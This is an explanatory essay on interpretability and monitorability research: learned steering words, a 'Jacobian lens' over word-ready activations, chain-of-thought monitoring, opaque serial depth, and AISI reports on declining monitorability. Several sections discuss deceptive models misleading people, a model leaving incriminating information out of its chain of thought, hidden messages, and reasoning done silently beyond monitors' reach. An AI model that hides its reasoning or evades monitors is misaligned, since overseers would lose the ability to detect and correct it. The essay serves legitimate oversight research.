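A third word was meant to show people what the model rates as a good answer. Gemma scored several of its answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense and others that were "extremely not" good. Gemma gave the first kind an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. In one example, the first request produced an effusive recipe for tiramisu and the second produced a refusal. The training prompts had never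 included "not", so the result shows that the model could combine the new word with ordinary English.

These results show that a new word can control a model, but nobody tested whether people learned anything from it. A user can type the word without knowing which answers the model rates as good, much as the bank's employee can say "gloobish". The researchers could have noticed that Gemma rated refusals poorly by reading the answers it had scored. The method also needs pairs of answers that differ in the relevant way, so it can't be used to name a state inside the model until somebody knows how that state affects what the model writes.

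### Lessons from the model itself

The grandmasters learned from fixed examples and couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should teach people through conversation. The model would track what a person knew and found confusing, and choose explanations slightly beyond their ability. A chess model might find that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slow manoeuvres, then give the unfamiliar concept a name and design puzzles to teach it.

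They also propose a way to test whether the lesson worked. For an input x and, where relevant, an output y, the concept has a correct label:

c = f(x, y)

For example, c might be whether the model would rate answer y to question x as good. After the conversation, the person predicts the labels of new cases, and the researchers count how many predictions are correct. If the researchers can't look up the correct labels, they can measure something else that learning the concept should improve, such as a chess player's rating.

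Kim and colleagues report no experiment. Suppose we test the bank's employee after lessons on the unexplained state, which is active for 200 out of 1,000 applicants. Someone who had learned nothing could score 80% by always answering "inactive", so a score of 85% would be only slightly better. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive cases would be better.

The test should also include cases that distinguish the concept from its nearest familiar substitute. An employee who had learned only to look for late-night shopping might do well until the test included nurses on night shifts, whose late shopping didn't activate the state. Without such cases, a good score might show only that the employee had found a useful substitute for the network's concept.

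Teaching by conversation also depends on how accurately the model explains itself. Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't correctly explain why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model could mislead its students. They recommend examining a model's internals directly when the stakes are high. The prediction test offers some protection because it compares what people have learned with the model's behaviour rather than its explanations. But a model could explain its usual behaviour accurately and leave out a rare exception that the test cases didn't cover.

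Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to give explanations that fit the effects of changes it had not chosen.

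## Measuring how much people can still read as models change

Findings about one model may not hold for the next, because new training produces new activations. Olah conjectures that models become harder to read once they pass human ability. To test this, researchers would have to make the same measurement on several generations of models. They could measure how much of a network's activations people can put into words, or how well people can follow the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

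### States that are ready to become words

Researchers at Anthropic have built a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that an activation tends to make a model produce, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe how it works:

1. They run the model on a text and calculate how a tiny change to the activation at one layer would change the final layer, both at that position in the text and at every later one. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
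2. They average the tables over many positions and 1,000 texts.
3. They multiply an activation by the averaged table and apply the model's own last step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are the lens's output.

In symbols, where *h* is an activation, ℓ is a layer, and *t* and *t′* are positions in the text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

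The averaging separates a state's general effect on what the model is likely to say from its effect in any one text. Suppose strengthening a pattern raises the score of "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three texts, and changes the score of "eight" by 6, −5 and −1. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens would link the pattern with "spider" but not with "eight".

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. So the larger models were no harder to read on this test, although all three belong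 to the same generation and the questions were easy for them.

There are more word patterns than numbers in an activation, so a large enough combination of patterns could fit any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that such a combination can capture is the part that is ready to become words, and they call it the *J-space*. It accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations at any layer.

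This small word-ready part strongly affects the model's output. The researchers split the patterns for several concepts into the word-ready part and the rest, then replaced one of the two parts with the matching part from another concept. In one test, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it answered two-step questions like the one about the spider.

| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the top five answers | New answer to a two-step question |
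|---|---|---|
| The word-ready part | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the word-ready part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The word-ready part accounted for only 6–7% of the patterns' variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second. The last row suggests that the rest of a pattern affects these answers mainly by changing the word-ready part in later layers.

The researchers also blocked the word-ready part by removing the ten most active word patterns at every position, across a range of layers. They left in place the patterns for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. But the strongest block reduced its accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, and made it worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating,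 summarising and writing sonnets. The block impaired its school mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

### What the other 90% contains

Variance measures how much the numbers vary, not how much they mean, so this result doesn't show that people can read less than a tenth of the model. A state that isn't ready to become a word may still have ordinary content. For example, most of the variance in the concept patterns above was outside the word-ready part, although the researchers had made those patterns by asking the model about familiar things.

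In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must also have represented the language in some form that the swap didn't change. Line length gave a similar result. The model broke lines at about the right place without any numbers appearing in the lens, but numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. The same information can therefore be outside the word-ready part during one task and inside it during another.

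Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with a sparse autoencoder. Most of the autoencoder's directions were outside the word-ready part and mainly concerned syntax and low-level bookkeeping. This comparison is weaker evidence because the labels on such directions can be wrong.

The lens can name only concepts that have a single-word name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It also gives a list without grammar, so "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Natural language autoencoders can describe such relations, but they also invent details. At some positions, the researchers can't make sense of the lens's top words. They don't know whether these lists are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content they fail to recognise, and they haven't systematically studied how common such lists are. If the model has alien content, it could be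 in some of these lists or in states that the lens misses, but the 90% figure is not an estimate of how much there is.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that they believe exists in the brain. According to their theory, a small amount of information is available for speech, reasoning and planning at any moment, while most processing happens outside awareness. People can't report how they parse a sentence or keep their balance, but nobody infers from this that their brains use concepts beyond human understanding.

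Dehaene and Naccache find the parallel with the brain's workspace close, but with important differences. The brain keeps information in its workspace active through loops, whereas a transformer mostly passes information forwards. The J-space holds about 25 active word patterns, compared with the three or four items they give for human working memory. However, many of those patterns overlap in meaning. Later tests with lists of unrelated words found only one or two of them at any one layer and about six across all layers.

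They also point out that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour, and suspect that models do too. Earlier work by the same Anthropic group found that a model's description of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the method it had used. So even if a model can put something into words, we can't assume that it is describing its computation correctly.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

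Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading these steps gives people an unusual but imperfect way to notice when a model intends to misbehave, and that this opportunity could easily disappear.

To produce each word, a transformer passes information through its layers once, from first to last. It can send a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a word, which then becomes part of its input. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, some of the intermediate results have to appear in the text, where people may be able to read them.

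*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of basic operations the model can carry out without passing through anything people can read. Only operations that must wait for one another count. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper limits on this depth range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's limit.

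Within those limits, a model can still do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the Jacobian lens ranked 21, 42 and 49 first at successively later layers. People can therefore sometimes recover a step that the model didn't write, but they need access to its activations.

### What could make the text less useful

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for correct final answers, whether or not people can follow the steps. The model could therefore learn to leave out steps it can do internally, or to use words in ways people don't. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged that this kind of training had so far shaped written reasoning less than training on human text had, but warned that much more of it could change this. Rewarding readable text to prevent this is also risky. Sheffield,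 Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, advise caution about any training on the chain of thought, because it can make the text less useful to people monitoring the model.

A bigger change would be to let models reason in activations instead of words. In a design that researchers at Meta proposed in 2024, the model uses its final activation directly as its next input, without producing a word in between. The opaque depth is then roughly the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of steps. If the largest Gemma 3 model could take 1,000 such steps, its limit would rise from about 12,000 to about 12 million.

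But this calculation assumes that nobody can read the activations, which may be wrong. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the depth limit of a Google model that produces text by repeatedly revising a draft. The limit is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can't read the intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if they can. To decide whether a state is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone, or whether training pushed the state to resemble human text.

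Sheffield and colleagues use a version of the second approach, so that companies can calculate the depth before they train a model. For a standard transformer, it is approximately

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers are in an activation, and *S* is the length of the text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the size of the activations raises it only to 5,400, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles it. This helps to explain why the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. None of the open models they examined exceeds 17,000.

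This measure counts a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it. People can use it to detect when a new design allows much more unwritten reasoning, but not to tell whether they still understand what a model does write.

### What researchers have found so far

The clearest reported drop between two model generations comes from OpenAI, which found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear, but that public evidence is consistent with a deeper design being an important factor.

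Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it without a chain of thought on tasks from an earlier study, *Think Fast*, and roughly estimated that it completes half of the tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

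These results show how much reasoning a model could leave out, which may be more than it actually leaves out, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance. They still matter because tasks that are too long for the model to do silently are the only ones where people can rely on the argument that long reasoning must pass through text.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 written chains of thought from 12 open models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They gave progressively longer portions of each one to two much weaker models and checked whether the weaker models could reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39, but there were large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B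 fit the pattern, ranking first for accuracy and 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

This is modest evidence that ability and legibility can diverge. The weaker models are a doubtful substitute for human readers, since a person might easily fill in a step that a small model can't. Roytburg and colleagues also left out the leading companies' closed models, which show users only summaries of their reasoning.

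Legible reasoning can also be misleading. Roytburg and colleagues cite 2025 work by Samineni and colleagues, which found that reasoning models learn to write coherent text more than logically valid text. But the experiment that blocked the word-ready part suggests that written steps help the model solve mathematics problems, since writing them out protected it from the block.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked several of these properties while testing models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives an overview. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. According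 to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the hardest mathematics problems that earlier models could solve without written working would take a strong student about 6 minutes. The hardest that Astra could solve this way would take the student about 40 minutes.

These trends are worrying for people who supervise AI systems, but monitorability is broader than the ability to read a model's states. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. Monitorability could fall because a model leaves familiar facts out of its text, even if the model hasn't acquired any concept that people lack.

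### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers should give every generation of models the same tasks. The *Think Fast* tasks allow this for reasoning that a model doesn't write down, but Astra already solves nearly all of them, so they will be of little use for comparing it with its successors. Researchers should also compare models on tasks that are about equally hard for each one. A stronger model may write less about an easy problem only because it needs fewer steps, just as an adult shows less working than a child for 7 × 8.

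The readers should be people who don't know which model wrote the text, since those who expect newer models to be alien may give up on them sooner. Roytburg and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which Bhambri and colleagues asked people to judge whether chains of thought were interpretable. Other studies have used AI judges instead of people. To find a trend, researchers would have to repeat a study like Bhambri's on successive models, and for closed models they would need the companies to share the full chains of thought.

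Predictions guard against explanations that would fit any result. The *Think Fast* forecast is a good example because it gave a number and a date, and turned out to be too low. Several months before the December results, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight might deteriorate. Anyone reading a particular state should also write down what they expect to happen before anyone changes it. The researchers came close to this when they exchanged "spider" for "ant", because their reading implied a specific new answer.

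A count of what stayed unexplained is the hardest thing to find. Gurnee and colleagues don't report how many of the lens's lists made no sense to them. Other researchers could start counting such lists in open models, since Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the release of the lens's code and a public demonstration.

Suppose researchers picked 1,000 positions at random in an older model and 1,000 in a newer one, and showed readers the lens's list of words for each. Readers would either explain each list or mark it as unexplained. The researchers would also mix in lists of random words without telling readers which ones they were. If readers explained 850 of the older model's lists, 700 of the newer model's and hardly any of the random ones, people would have lost some access to what models represent, at least through this tool. If readers also explained most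 of the random lists, their explanations would be very little evidence that they understood the real ones. The newer model's 300 unexplained lists would be a good place to look for alien content, after researchers had used other tools to rule out noise and familiar ideas that have no one-word name.
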